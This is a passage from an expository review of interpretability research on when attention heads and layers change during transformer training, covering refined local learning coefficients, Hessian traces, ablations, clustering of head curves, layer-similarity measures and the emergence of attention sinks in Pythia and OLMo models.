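The same thing could happen in a transformer. Suppose a previous-token head finishes developing early and an induction head begins to use its output later. Disturbing the previous-token head now raises the loss more than before, so its curve can bend upward at the same time as the induction head's. Both heads would seem to have changed, though only the induction head had. A change in the unembedding, which every head depends on, could bend all the curves at once. We need a second kind of measure to tell whether one head changed or both.

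### Hessian traces, ablations and attention patterns

Researchers have applied three other kinds of measure to the same two-layer model. Two of them also work through the loss.

The *Hessian trace* measures curvature. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of the loss, and its trace is the sum of the loss's curvatures along each weight. In the (ab − 1)² example, the trace for a alone is 2b², so it rises from 0 to 2 as b moves. The trace of a whole network is also the sum of the traces of its parts, so it cannot reveal an interaction. For example, a² + b² and (ab − 1)² can both have a trace of 4 at a minimum, although their LLCs differ.

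An *ablation score* is the increase in loss when researchers replace a head's output with something uninformative. The replacement is zero in zero ablation, the head's average output in mean ablation, and the head's output on a different text in resampling ablation. In the example, setting a to zero leaves the loss unchanged if b is 0 and raises it by 1 if b is 1. The ablation score of a can therefore change even when a does not, as can the refined LLC and the Hessian trace.

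*Attention-pattern scores* measure where a head attends, without using the loss. Hoogland and colleagues used one that measures attention to the previous token. Another, the prefix-matching score, measures attention to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, which is where an induction head attends. A first-layer previous-token head keeps the same score when a second-layer head begins to use its output.

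The table compares the results for four heads. The first number in a label is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. Multigram heads mostly memorize common sequences.

| Head | Refined LLC | Hessian trace | Ablation scores | Attention pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:0, a multigram head | Higher than other multigram heads in its layer, but similar in shape | Peaks at about the same time as the other multigram heads | Much higher than the others, with a different shape, until LM5 | Spread over earlier spaces at step 8,500, but mostly not by the end |
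| 0:5, which attends to the current token | Clearly distinct | Distinct by its size | Rise from late LM2 to a peak in LM4, clearest with resampling | Almost entirely on the current token |
| 1:6, an induction head | Grouped with 1:7 | Could pass for a multigram head | Not clearly distinct | Prefix matching rises in LM4 |
| 1:7, an induction head | Grouped with 1:6 | Peaks later than the other heads | Clear rise in LM4 | Prefix matching rises in LM4 |

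Head 0:0 best shows why it helps to use more than one measure. The ablation scores showed that it was unusual for most of training, and its attention pattern supports this, since at step 8,500 it was attending to spaces. The shape of its refined LLC curve showed this less clearly, but did indicate that the head would end up as an ordinary multigram head. The refined LLC was more useful for head 1:6, which it grouped with the other induction head, as the attention scores did. The Hessian trace and the ablation scores made 1:6 hard to distinguish from the multigram heads.

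For the network as a whole, the Hessian trace showed changes at the LM1–LM2 and LM3–LM4 boundaries but not at LM2–LM3. It also kept rising after LM4, when the LLC had almost leveled off. This may be because the loss was getting steeper around a solution of similar complexity, since steepness affects the trace but not the LLC as defined. Where the two measures agree, a shared error is unlikely, because the trace comes from second derivatives at a single point and the LLC from gradients at many nearby points. The trace needs less tuning than the LLC, but the curves for individual heads were so noisy that Wang and colleagues often could not tell a real turning point from a chance fluctuation. They considered the results on code inconclusive.

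The three kinds of ablation mostly produced curves of the same shape. One exception was head 1:3, whose curve peaked at the boundary between LM2 and LM3 only under zero ablation. This peak might be an artifact, because an output of exactly zero can be unlike anything the head normally produces. Resampling separated the types of head best, and at the end of training it ranked the heads in nearly the same order as the refined LLC did. Ablation also generally takes less compute than the refined LLC.

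Attention-pattern scores come closest to the second kind of measure that the two-weight example calls for, but researchers need to know what pattern to look for. There is no standard score for the model's 11 multigram heads. The scores also don't measure what a head copies after attending to a token. An induction head's score can change because an earlier head changed, since attention in the second layer depends on what the first layer has written into the residual stream.

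Weights can move between two checkpoints without changing what a network computes. If one matrix feeds directly into another, for example, doubling the first and halving the second leaves the result unchanged. A head may therefore still be doing the same thing after its weights have moved. Measuring how far weights have moved can only establish that a component has not changed, as in the two-weight example, where the weight a does not move at all.

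### How accurate the estimates are

The estimator assumes that the checkpoint is at a local minimum. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is unlikely in the middle of training, when they need the estimates. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training as long as the localization was strong enough, although stable estimates can still be wrong.

Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, give a theoretical reason why the method can still work. They break the patterns in a body of text into components, or modes, of different sizes, and show that LLC estimates are insensitive to modes below a certain threshold. An estimate therefore describes how the network fits a simplified version of the text, without the finest detail. The inverse temperature determines how much detail affects the estimate.

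The published experiments use low values of nβ, which give a coarse resolution. For a million texts, Watanabe's value of β would make nβ about 72,000, whereas Wang and colleagues used 30 and Hoogland and colleagues about 22. Hoogland and colleagues chose a low value because a high one requires very small steps and long chains. With a low value, however, the samples do not stay in the tiny neighborhood that the definition describes. Their LLC estimates for the whole network rose by about 58 during training. Dividing this by 22 shows that the random changes raised the loss by about 2.6 nats more at the end of training than at the start, which is over half of the total reduction in loss from training.

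Localization also makes the estimate depend partly on the steepness of the loss, which should not affect the LLC. For a single weight w with loss kw², the true LLC is 1/2 for every k. The estimator with the published settings gives 30k / (60k + 200), which is 0.48 when k is 100 and 0.12 when k is 1.

Wang and colleagues know that the magnitudes of their estimates may be off, since nobody knows the true values for a transformer. They trust the order more, believing that a head with a higher estimate than another also has a higher true value. This is a reasonable working assumption, but the same formula shows how it can fail. A component with two gentle weights (k = 1) has a true LLC of 1 and an estimate of 0.23. A component with one steep weight (k = 100) has a true LLC of 1/2 and an estimate of 0.48, so the estimates reverse the true order. Heads in the same model have the same number of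 weights, but they may well differ in steepness.

Exact values exist for only a few kinds of model. The method of Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues is limited to two weights. For three-layer networks, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper limits at the most irregular minima, where an earlier formula does not directly apply. Sampling methods can also be checked against each other. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) found that SGLD agreed with a slower, more careful sampler on a small network, with datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. However, the theoretical guarantee that the estimates are unbiased does not extend to SGLD.

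The most thorough test so far uses deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by one matrix after another and whose exact LLCs are known. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, compared five samplers on such networks, the largest with about 100 million weights. Every sampler gave an accurate average at some step size, but at the step sizes where SGLD did so, many of its individual runs failed. RMSPropSGLD, a variant that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes. On the larger networks, it also ranked pairs of estimates correctly over a wider range, so how reliable the ranking is depends on the sampler and its settings.

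SGLD's errors also depended on the kind of solution. In a separate test on smaller networks, its estimates were accurate at typical minima but too low at the most degenerate ones, where the weights can vary most with little effect on the loss. This complicates dating a change, because a network can become more or less degenerate during training. If a head moves to a simpler solution, its true LLC falls, and SGLD may exaggerate the fall.

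Hitchcock and Hoogland then estimated the refined LLC of one attention head in a four-layer transformer, where the true value is unknown. They tried step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.003, a range that includes the 0.001 used by Wang and colleagues. RMSPropSGLD produced similar curves over most of this range and failed visibly when the step size was too large. Plain SGLD produced less consistent curves and could return believable but wrong values without warning. Wang and colleagues used plain SGLD, so a small bend in one of their curves is less trustworthy than a large one, at least until someone reproduces it with other step sizes or another sampler.

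## Comparing when attention heads change

With a separate curve for each head, researchers can compare when the heads changed. If the heads reorganized together during a stage, their curves should turn at about the same time or in a regular order. To test this, researchers need to estimate when each head changed, how wrong that estimate could be, and how close together the changes would be if the heads changed independently.

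### From curves to dates

The comparison takes five steps:

1. Choose one measure and one collection of texts, and compute a curve for every head from the same checkpoints.
2. Smooth all the curves in the same way and mark the same landmark on each, such as the start of a rise, its steepest point or its peak. A head that rises early but slowly may start before another head and peak after it, so mixing landmarks can reverse the order.
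3. Give each date an uncertainty. Repeat the estimate with different random noise, sampler settings and amounts of smoothing, and see how far the date moves. The uncertainty should be at least as wide as the gap between checkpoints.
4. Subtract the earliest date from the latest and divide by the length of the stage.
5. Repeat the comparison on training runs with other random starting weights. Match heads by what they do, because their labels mean nothing from one run to the next. The only induction head was 1:0 in one of the runs that Wang and colleagues made and 1:6 in another.

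The answer can depend on how researchers analyze the data. Hoogland and colleagues warn that their stage boundaries depend on the checkpoint spacing, the smoothing, the time axis, and how close to zero a slope must be to count as a plateau. Once they had made these choices, a program could place the boundaries without further judgment. Anyone can repeat that procedure, but different choices could produce different stages.

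The choice of time axis affects when heads seem to change fastest. Hoogland and colleagues measured slopes against the logarithm of training time, because the loss and the LLC both change less as training goes on. Using a log axis leaves a curve's peak at the same step but moves the steepest point of a rise later, because the slope against log time is the ordinary slope multiplied by the step number. Suppose two heads have S-shaped (logistic) curves that are both steepest at step 10,000, but one makes three quarters of its rise over 4,000 steps and the other over 12,000. On a log axis, their steepest points move to about steps 10,200 and 11,600, so two simultaneous changes seem to be 1,400 steps apart. The axis also affects how long a stage looks. LM4 is longer than LM2 in steps, but on a log axis LM2 is nearly three times as long.

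Heavy smoothing can merge two nearby turns into one, and light smoothing leaves noise that looks like extra turns. Checkpoint spacing is a smaller problem for this model because Hoogland and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 10 steps and mostly analyzed every tenth one, which is close enough together for stages that last thousands of steps.

The texts and the sampler settings can also shift the measured date of a change. Wang and colleagues recomputed the whole-network LLC of the same training run on many kinds of text. In the original curve, the fall that marks LM3 lasted from step 6,500 to step 8,500. On some of the new texts it lasted from about 5,500 to 8,000, and on simple stories, computer code and text in various human languages it flattened out. Wang and colleagues attribute these differences more to a slight increase in nβ, one of the sampler settings, than to the texts. The start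 of a 2,000-step stage thus moved by about 1,000 steps although the network was the same, so a gap of a few hundred steps between two heads around LM3 is weak evidence that they changed at different times.

### How close the dates would fall by chance

If several heads change at unrelated times within the same stage, and every moment in the stage is equally likely, two changes will be a third of the stage apart on average. Under the same assumptions, the table shows how close together all the changes would have to be for such a close grouping to occur by chance only 5% of the time.

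| Number of heads | All dates must fall within this share of the stage |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 25% |
| 8 | 53% |
| 16 | 74% |

For two heads in LM4, 2.5% of the stage is about 215 steps, or roughly two of the analyzed checkpoints, so a single pair can hardly ever give good evidence of synchrony. Sixteen heads seem to give much better evidence, but the 74% figure assumes that their dates are independent, and the heads share their training text, loss and residual stream. If heads of the same type tend to change at similar times, the two-layer model's 16 heads may provide little more evidence than four independent heads. Comparing every pair doesn't help, because all 120 pairs come from one training run.

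In an invented example, a training stage lasts from step 10,000 to step 20,000, and four attention heads change during it. The researchers train the network twice.

| Head | Date in run 1 | Date in run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 11,000 ± 500 | 14,000 ± 500 |
| Q | 11,500 ± 500 | 14,500 ± 500 |
| R | 12,000 ± 500 | 12,000 ± 500 |
| S | 18,000 ± 500 | 17,500 ± 500 |

In run 1, the dates when the four heads changed span 7,000 steps, or 70% of the stage. Four unrelated dates would span 60% on average, so the four heads as a group show no sign of changing together. P, Q and R look more synchronized, since they changed within 1,000 steps of one another. Three heads chosen in advance would change that close together by chance about 3% of the time. But the researchers picked the closest three of the four after seeing the dates, which raises the chance to about 10%.

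In run 2, P and Q both changed 3,000 steps later than in run 1, but R did not, so it was probably a coincidence that all three changed around the same time in run 1. P and Q may be linked, or something else may have delayed both.

### Curves that start alike and diverge

Wang and colleagues computed the refined LLC of all 16 heads in the two-layer model over the 50,000 steps of training. Early on, the curves within each layer looked much the same. They then separated into groups with different heights, shapes and turning points.

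To test whether these groups were meaningful, Wang and colleagues also classified the heads by what they did at the end of training. Previous-token and current-token heads were easy to recognize from where they attended. The researchers also applied mean ablation to each head and searched 100,000 samples of text for the 1,000 tokens whose predictions worsened most. A program then checked whether each of these tokens completed a repeated sequence, closed a bracket or similar pair, or finished a common phrase. Some labels are less certain than others. Heads 1:5 and 0:7 are both labeled bracket-matching heads, but brackets and similar pairs account for 98% of the tokens for 1:5 and only 23% for 0:7. Wang and colleagues inspected the doubtful cases by hand.

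The heads were classified as two previous-token heads (0:1 and 0:4), one current-token head (0:5), two induction heads (1:6 and 1:7) and 11 multigram heads, which include the bracket-matching ones. Heads of the same type tended to have similar refined LLC curves throughout training. In the second layer, a curve's final height also matched how much the head had to store. Multigram heads that had memorized more sequences had higher final values, and heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction, had lower ones.

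### Four ways of clustering the curves

Judging by eye which curves belong together is risky when the researcher already knows the types. Wang and colleagues therefore gave the curves to four clustering algorithms, which sort items into groups by similarity:

- *Euclidean K-means* looks for a chosen number of groups in which each curve is as close as possible to the group's average, comparing the curves step by step.
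- *Dynamic time warping K-means* first stretches or compresses the time axis to line the curves up.
- *Hierarchical agglomerative clustering* starts with each head in its own group and keeps merging the two groups that are cheapest to merge, measured by the added variation within groups.
- *Shape-based K-means* compares the shapes of the curves and ignores differences in scale and offset.

Wang and colleagues represented each head as two curves joined end to end, one for general text and one for code. The four algorithms agreed closely on the second layer. They separated the induction heads from the six multigram heads when using two groups, and also split the multigram heads into three pairs when using four. One pair was the two bracket-matching heads, 1:3 and 1:5, but the researchers found no obvious difference in behavior between the other two pairs.

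The clusters matched the head types less closely in the first layer. With two groups, the algorithms put the current-token head, both previous-token heads and multigram head 0:0 in one group, and the remaining multigram heads in the other. With three groups, either 0:0 or the current-token head split off, depending on the algorithm. Head 0:0 spent part of training attending to spaces, which is a reason to separate it, but the clusters still do not match the types at every setting.

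The algorithms need to know how many groups to look for, and Wang and colleagues chose the numbers by looking at the plots. For their main results they used Euclidean K-means with three or four groups in the first layer and two or four in the second. They also tried three standard scores for judging a clustering:

- The *silhouette score* compares how similar each curve is to its own group and to other groups.
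- The *Calinski-Harabasz index* compares the variation between groups with the variation within them.
- The *Davies-Bouldin index* measures how similar each group is to the group most like it.

None of these scores worked well. Wang and colleagues suggest that eight curves per layer are too few, and that scores based on Euclidean distance may be unsuitable when the shape of a curve matters more than its height. Without a working score, the number of groups rests only on the researchers' judgment. The match in the second layer is also less striking than it looks, because a random choice of two heads out of eight would have a 1 in 28 chance of picking the two induction heads.

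The better evidence comes from three other training runs, whose heads Wang and colleagues sorted using the shape-based groups they had fitted to the original run. The groups mostly matched the heads' types, but in one run a previous-token head landed in the current-token group, and in another the current-token head did not stand out. The link between a head's type and how it develops is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one run.

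But heads can develop similarly at different times. Dynamic time warping is designed to remove differences in timing, so two heads that follow the same course thousands of steps apart can be put in the same group. The agreement between the four algorithms is evidence that heads with the same job develop in similar ways, but it doesn't show whether they do so at the same time.

### Two induction heads, thousands of steps apart

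Heads 1:6 and 1:7 are the same type of head in the same layer, and most of the clusterings put them together. On general text, their refined LLCs are almost identical at the end of training. On code, 1:6 has a much higher value, and 1:7 reaches both its steepest point and its peak several thousand steps before 1:6.

Wang and colleagues checked this by ablating each head separately and measuring in-context learning. When they ablated 1:6, in-context learning appeared at about the time 1:7's curve peaked. When they ablated 1:7, it appeared later, at about the time 1:6's curve peaked. They also computed one refined LLC for both heads together, and it peaked when the intact model's in-context learning stopped improving. The whole model's seemingly single improvement therefore has two parts, the first made possible by 1:7 and the second by 1:6.

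LM4 lasts 8,500 steps. Wang and colleagues describe the gap between the two heads forming only as "several thousand steps", without an uncertainty, but even 3,000 steps would be about a third of the stage. Two unrelated changes in the same stage would be about that far apart on average, so there is no sign that the two heads formed in sync, beyond forming in the same stage.

The order of the two heads is less certain than the gap, because the Hessian trace conflicts with the other measures. On that trace, 1:7 peaks later than the other heads, and 1:6 has two peaks. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the second was a real turning point or noise. The choice of text may matter too. Head 1:6 is more involved than 1:7 in repeated sequences with punctuation and special characters, which are common in code, so its late peak could partly mark when it became useful for code. The ablations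 make this unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the in-context learning score is not specific to code.

Heads 1:6 and 1:7 work in parallel, so neither takes the other's output as input. An induction head can also form without a second one, as happened in two of the four runs. It therefore seems fair to count the formation of 1:6 and 1:7 as two events within one stage, though both may rely on the same earlier heads.

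Timing is much weaker evidence about the link between previous-token heads and induction heads. Hoogland and colleagues found that attention to the previous token rose during LM3 and LM4 in the two heads that became part of the induction circuit, after a small increase in some first-layer heads during LM2. The prefix-matching scores of the induction heads rose in LM4. The parts of the circuit therefore did not all change at once, but this isn't evidence against integration, because an induction head may be able to develop only after a previous-token head provides a usable signal.

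The four runs contain one hint of such a link. Each run had as many previous-token heads as induction heads, with one of each in two runs and two of each in the other two. If each number were equally likely to be one or two, and the numbers were unrelated, they would match in all four runs about 6% of the time. Four runs are too few to settle whether the link exists.

Attention heads also change at different times in models other than this small one. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) reports that among the three layers examined in Pythia-1.4B, a model with 1.4 billion parameters, heads in the middle one specialized fastest. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) describes heads that mattered early in training but lost influence as others took over, and finds that patterns of specialization differed between random seeds. Heads may also need different amounts of training data to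 specialize. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, found that heads specialized for grammatical relations emerged in the language model BERT as the training set grew.

### Four runs and a missing stage

Wang and colleagues trained the two-layer model three more times with the same settings but different random starting weights. The refined LLC curves were very similar across the four runs, and every run had one current-token head, at least one previous-token head and at least one induction head. The whole-network LLC curve was less consistent, and in some runs it never fell between LM2 and LM4, so those runs had no LM3. But in every run the refined LLCs of the multigram heads began to fall after LM2.

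Simple addition can explain how the local change could be present while the stage is missing. Suppose the whole network's LLC roughly equals the sum of its components' LLCs. This is only an approximation, because components interact. In the original run, the whole-network LLC fell by only about 1.6 during LM3. The figures below are invented, but those in the first case are chosen to give a similar fall.

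| Change over the same 2,000 steps | Run with LM3 | Run without LM3 |
|---|---|---|
| Multigram heads, in total | −5.0 | −5.0 |
| All other components, in total | +3.5 | +5.5 |
| Whole network | −1.5 | +0.5 |

The multigram heads do the same thing in both runs, but in the run without LM3, other components start to grow slightly earlier, and their growth hides the multigram heads' fall. A researcher with only the whole-network curve would conclude that one run had gone through an extra stage. On this account, LM3 is a period when the falling curves happen to outweigh the rising ones, and whether it appears depends on how the local changes overlap. When Wang and colleagues measured the heads on the predictions of a one-layer model, the values during LM3 began to fall for the multigram heads in the first layer and rose for heads in the second.

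Another possible explanation is measurement error. The fall in LM3 is small, and it flattened out even in the original run when Wang and colleagues used different texts and sampler settings, so some of the runs that seem to lack LM3 might show it under the old settings. The additional runs could also differ in how strongly their heads interact, which would change the whole-network value without changing any single head's curve in the same way. It would be useful to know whether LM3 is missing from the runs with only one induction head, since those runs have a simpler induction circuit.

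The result is harder to interpret because Hoogland and colleagues had earlier reported LM1 to LM4 in all five of their runs, using the same architecture. Different definitions of the stages may explain part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues identify LM3 with a fall in the LLC, whereas Hoogland and colleagues place boundaries at plateaus, and a curve can level off twice without falling in between. The simplest way to settle this would be to apply the same sampler settings and boundary rule to all the runs.

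The multigram heads may themselves have changed together. Their values fall after LM2 in every run, and in the original run the Hessian traces of those in the first layer peak at about the same time, near the end of LM2 or LM3. But a single change elsewhere in the network could also have bent all these curves at once. "After LM2" is also imprecise, and nobody has published turning points with uncertainties for the 11 heads.

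### Heads that divide a task between them

Simpler models make it easier to see what each head is doing when a curve bends. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained one-layer, attention-only transformers to sort lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50. The main model had two heads. The researchers could separate each head into a part that determines which numbers the head attends to and a part that determines what it copies to the output.

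The model learned to sort within about a hundred steps, while the loss fell steeply and the LLC rose. Both measures then leveled off for a time, and the two heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers. Later, the LLC fell and the heads divided the numbers between them, each copying its own blocks of the range. This division seems to have produced a simpler solution than having both heads copy the same numbers.

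This is a more convincing case of joint change than the two induction heads. The changes in the two heads have to fit together, because if one head stopped copying the numbers from 20 to 30 and the other did not cover them, the model would sort those numbers badly. When Urdshals and Urdshals trained the model on lists whose numbers were closer together, one head's share of the numbers gradually shrank while the other head took over. They did not hold one head fixed during training to see what the other would do, so they could only infer the dependence from how the model works.

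The LLC also fell slightly in a model with only one head, which has nothing to divide, so this division does not account for the whole fall. Weight decay, a setting that pushes weights toward zero during training, did not cause the fall. Without it, the LLC still fell between about steps 2,000 and 10,000 as the heads specialized, although the division was less clean. In three runs of the main model with different random seeds, the number of blocks varied by at most one.

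Urdshals and Urdshals placed their stage boundaries partly by eye, using changes in the heads as well as bends in the curves. They note that a rule based only on the curves' peaks and troughs would have removed the stage in which the heads overlap. A head can also change without a visible change in the LLC. In a model with three heads, each head first handled a share of the numbers. At around step 5,900, the third head switched to lowering the scores of numbers that the other two were copying. The loss on lists with more closely spaced numbers changed, but the LLC and the loss on the kind of lists used in training did not.

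Even within one head, different parts can develop at different times. *Measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers* reports that the heads in the two-head sorting model began to divide the numbers they copied at around step 1,000, as the LLC started to fall. Their attention patterns changed only slightly then, and settled into clear blocks long after the LLC had stabilized. Assigning each head a single date would miss one of its two changes.

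## Comparing when layers change, in small and large models

Models with one or two layers cannot show much about the order in which layers change. Researchers began studying that order in deeper networks years before anyone computed a refined LLC. They first concluded that the lower layers, nearest the input, settle before the higher ones.

### Lower layers settle first

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, compared each layer during training with the same layer at the end. They could not simply match neuron to neuron, because two versions of a layer can carry the same information in different combinations of neurons. Their method compares the combinations instead:

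1. Run the same inputs through the checkpoint and the final network, and record the output of every neuron in the layer.
2. For each version, keep the combinations of neurons that account for 99% of the variation in the outputs.
3. Find the pair of combinations, one from each version, with the highest correlation. Then find the next pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on until none are left.
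4. Average the correlations.

A score of 1 means each version is a linear recombination of the other. Raghu and colleagues trained two image classifiers, a convolutional network and a residual network, on a standard set of small photographs and computed these scores for each. In both networks, the layers near the input reached their final form first, except for the very top layers.

They then used this order to save computation, stopping updates to the lowest layer early in training, then to the next one, and so on up the network. Networks trained this way were more accurate on new images than networks trained normally, so the upper layers evidently did not depend on further changes to the lower ones.

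Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, found that many of the correlations in the plain average were still changing long after the network's performance had leveled off, which suggested that they described noise. Morcos and colleagues therefore gave more weight to combinations that account for more of the layer's output. With this weighting, they found the same bottom-up order in LSTMs, an older kind of language model that reads a text one token at a time. In the deepest LSTM, the result changed noticeably when they used the plain average instead.

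Work on transformers often uses a third score, centered kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ × ‖BᵀB‖)

Here A is the table of the layer's outputs at the checkpoint, and B is the table of its outputs at the end of training, both with the average of each column subtracted. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Whether a layer seems to have settled can depend on the score used. For example, a hypothetical layer has two unrelated neurons, and the first varies five times as much as the second. At some checkpoint, the first neuron already behaves exactly as it will at the end of training, while the second is unrelated to its final version.

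| Score | Similarity to the final layer |
|---|---|
| Plain average of the correlations | 0.50 |
| Weighted average | 0.83 |
| CKA | 0.998 |

By CKA this layer has finished changing, and by the plain average it is halfway there.

In *Tending Towards Stability*, Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024) applied CKA to five Pythia models with between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia's developers released checkpoints from the whole of training. For each layer, Diehl Martinez and colleagues measured what the attention part and the feed-forward part add to the residual stream. The feed-forward part, which the two-layer model lacks, processes each token separately. Lower layers settled before higher ones at every size, but the delay was much shorter in the largest model. A fifth of the way through training, nearly all of that model's layers resembled their final state. Average similarity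 to the final state was 0.7 for its attention parts and 0.8 for its feed-forward parts, against about 0.5 in the two smallest models.

A fifth of training is about 29,000 steps, and Diehl Martinez and colleagues examined checkpoints 10,000 steps apart for most of the run. Layers that settled several thousand steps apart would therefore look simultaneous, which could make a whole network seem to settle at once. A stricter measure also puts settling later in training. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) describes each layer with a dictionary of its own outputs and compares the dictionaries. In Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters, only the first two layers reached their final state before the end of training, and they did so in the last third.

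In both studies, lower layers settle first, but this order is partly a result of how settling is measured. A layer's output depends on its input as well as its weights. If the fifth layer's weights were frozen at step 1,000, its output would still change while the first four layers kept learning. A higher layer can therefore seem unsettled only because the layers below it are still changing. The refined LLC has a similar problem, since a head's value can change when another part of the network does.

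Similarity to the final state also measures when a layer stops changing, not when it started or when it changed fastest. A network's lower layers could settle first even if a particular reorganization began in the upper layers.

### A collapse that begins at the output end

One small transformer comes close to this. Besides their language model, Hoogland and colleagues trained a model with about 50,000 parameters on a regression task. Each input sequence is a list of pairs (x, y), where y is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, plus some noise. The weights are hidden and change from one sequence to the next, so the model has to work them out from the earlier pairs to predict the next y.

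Hoogland and colleagues again divided training into stages at the plateaus of the LLC. In the first stage, LR1 (up to step 1,000), the model learned the best prediction it could make without using the earlier pairs. In LR2 (to step 40,000), it learned to use them. In LR3 (to step 126,000) and LR4 (to step 320,000), it kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on sequences with unusually large inputs, and the LLC fell substantially.

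The clearest internal change in LR3 and LR4 was in the normalization modules. These multiply each of the residual stream's 64 dimensions by a separate weight before another part of the network reads it. A weight of zero blocks that dimension from being read. During these two stages, a large fraction of the weights in the last normalization module, just before the unembedding, went to zero, as did many of the unembedding's own weights. By the end, the model computed its output from only a handful of dimensions.

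Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall in the LLC. A dimension's effect on the answer depends on the product of its normalization weight and its unembedding weight. If both are zero, changing either one alone does nothing, as with the loss a²b² in the earlier two-weight example.

The collapse was most extensive at the output end, but in LR4 it also occurred in earlier normalization modules, especially the one before the first attention block. The collapse at the output came first and may have caused the others. Once the unembedding no longer uses most dimensions, anything that other parts write there is wasted, so earlier modules may stop using some dimensions too. Alternatively, the same pressure toward a simpler solution may act on every module but take longer to show in some, in which case the modules would collapse in the same order without affecting one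 another.

The collapse appeared next in the normalization module before the first attention block, which gives some reason to doubt that it simply spread from the output. That module is at the opposite end of the network and reads directly from the embedding, which had begun its own collapse near the end of LR2, before LR3 started. One of the embedding's directions came to carry only about 3% of the variation in the stream, against roughly 24% for each of the others. The first normalization module may therefore have followed the embedding. Researchers could test this by repeating the run with the last module's weights held fixed from step 40,000 and checking whether the first module still collapses.

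A change that moves from one module to another can still be a single reorganization if each module's change depends on the others. But then one stage should contain the whole change, and here the changes cross stage boundaries. The collapse at the output runs through both LR3 and LR4. The positional weights began to collapse in LR2 and continued in LR3, and the loss of accuracy on large inputs was greatest between about steps 75,000 and 130,000, on both sides of the boundary at step 126,000. Either these changes form one reorganization that extends over parts of three stages, or each stage contains pieces of several separate changes.

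### Attention sinks in three larger models

The strongest candidate for a change across a whole network comes from a much larger model. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed the attention heads of three language models through training, using up to 10 checkpoints for each:

- *Pythia 1B* has 16 layers of eight heads and trained on a collection of text called the Pile.
- *OLMo 1B* has 16 layers of 16 heads. Xu gives its training text as another collection, DCLM.
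- *OLMoE 1B-7B* is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it uses only some of its feed-forward weights for each token (about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters are active at a time). Xu gives its training text as DCLM too.

The change concerns *attention sinks*. In trained language models, many heads put most of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. A head's attention from any one token has to add up to 100%, so it must go somewhere. Putting it on the first token may let the head contribute little when its output wouldn't be useful.

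To find these heads, Xu used 2,000 sequences of random tokens and measured how strongly each head attended to certain positions, such as the first token, the previous token or the token an induction head would attend to. A head's *selectivity* for a position is its attention there divided by its typical attention elsewhere. Xu counted a head as a sink if its selectivity was highest for the first token and at least 30.

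| Tokens seen so far | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 11% | | |
| 20 to 23 billion | 30% | 0% | 4% |
| 52 billion | | 0% | |
| 80 billion | 46% | | |
| 104 to 117 billion | | 7% | 42% |
| 264 billion | | 70% | |
| 300 to 419 billion | 58% (end) | | 51% |
| 1,350 to 1,677 billion | | 81% | 72% |
| End of training | 58% | 81% | 76% |

The closest result in this literature to a whole network changing in the same period comes from OLMo 1B, where the share of sink heads jumped from 7% to 70% between two checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, 19 heads were sinks, all in layers 3 to 5 (counting from zero). At the second, 180 heads were sinks, with some in every layer from 2 to 15. Eleven of those layers had gone from no sinks to between 6 and 16 each.

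The other two models acquired their sinks gradually, so sinks can develop without a jump. But whether a rise looks sudden depends on the time axis. Xu spaced the checkpoints roughly logarithmically. On that scale, OLMo 1B's share of sinks rose by about 54 percentage points per doubling of training, compared with 10 in Pythia 1B (from 6 to 80 billion tokens) and 16 in OLMoE (from 20 to 104 billion). Over the same intervals, the share rose by between 0.4 and 0.5 percentage points per billion tokens in all three models. OLMo's jump came later in training, when Xu's checkpoints were further apart, and this accounts for much of the contrast.

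Counting heads above a threshold can also make a change look more abrupt than it was. If many heads slowly became more selective at the same rate, they would all pass the threshold of 30 at about the same time. Xu followed one sink head in each model and found that its output started becoming more varied two to four checkpoints before the head passed the threshold.

In all three models, sinks first appeared above the bottom two layers, and layers 0 and 1 had none at any checkpoint. In Pythia 1B, the first sinks were in layers 6 to 8 and 10 to 14, and layers 2 and 3 never acquired any. In OLMoE, they also appeared first in the middle, in layers 7 to 10, 12 and 13, and layer 2 had none until about halfway through training. Xu describes this order as starting in the middle and moving outward. That description fits OLMo 1B less well, because its sinks began in layers 3 to 5 of 16. Xu's account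 of OLMo 1B is also slightly inconsistent, since it dates the first sink, in layer 4, to 10 billion tokens, but the published counts show none at 52 billion.

A single change might produce sinks in many layers. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B, the first token's vector in the residual stream suddenly becomes very large at around layer 2, where attention to that token also jumps. Every later layer reads the same stream, so this one vector could draw attention from heads throughout the network. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) adds some causal evidence, since altering the stream after one layer changed the sinks in later layers. Both results describe how text passes through the layers of a trained model, so they don't show that the large vector came before the sinks during training.

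A training experiment is consistent with this account but cannot confirm it. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) trained a model with the architecture of Pythia-410M and found that attention to the first token rose sharply in the middle and later layers. A second version with gates on the attention output developed much weaker sinks and a less dominant first-token vector. The gates seem to remove some of the need for sinks. But they changed the architecture throughout the network, so the comparison does not show whether sinks in one layer depend on those in another.

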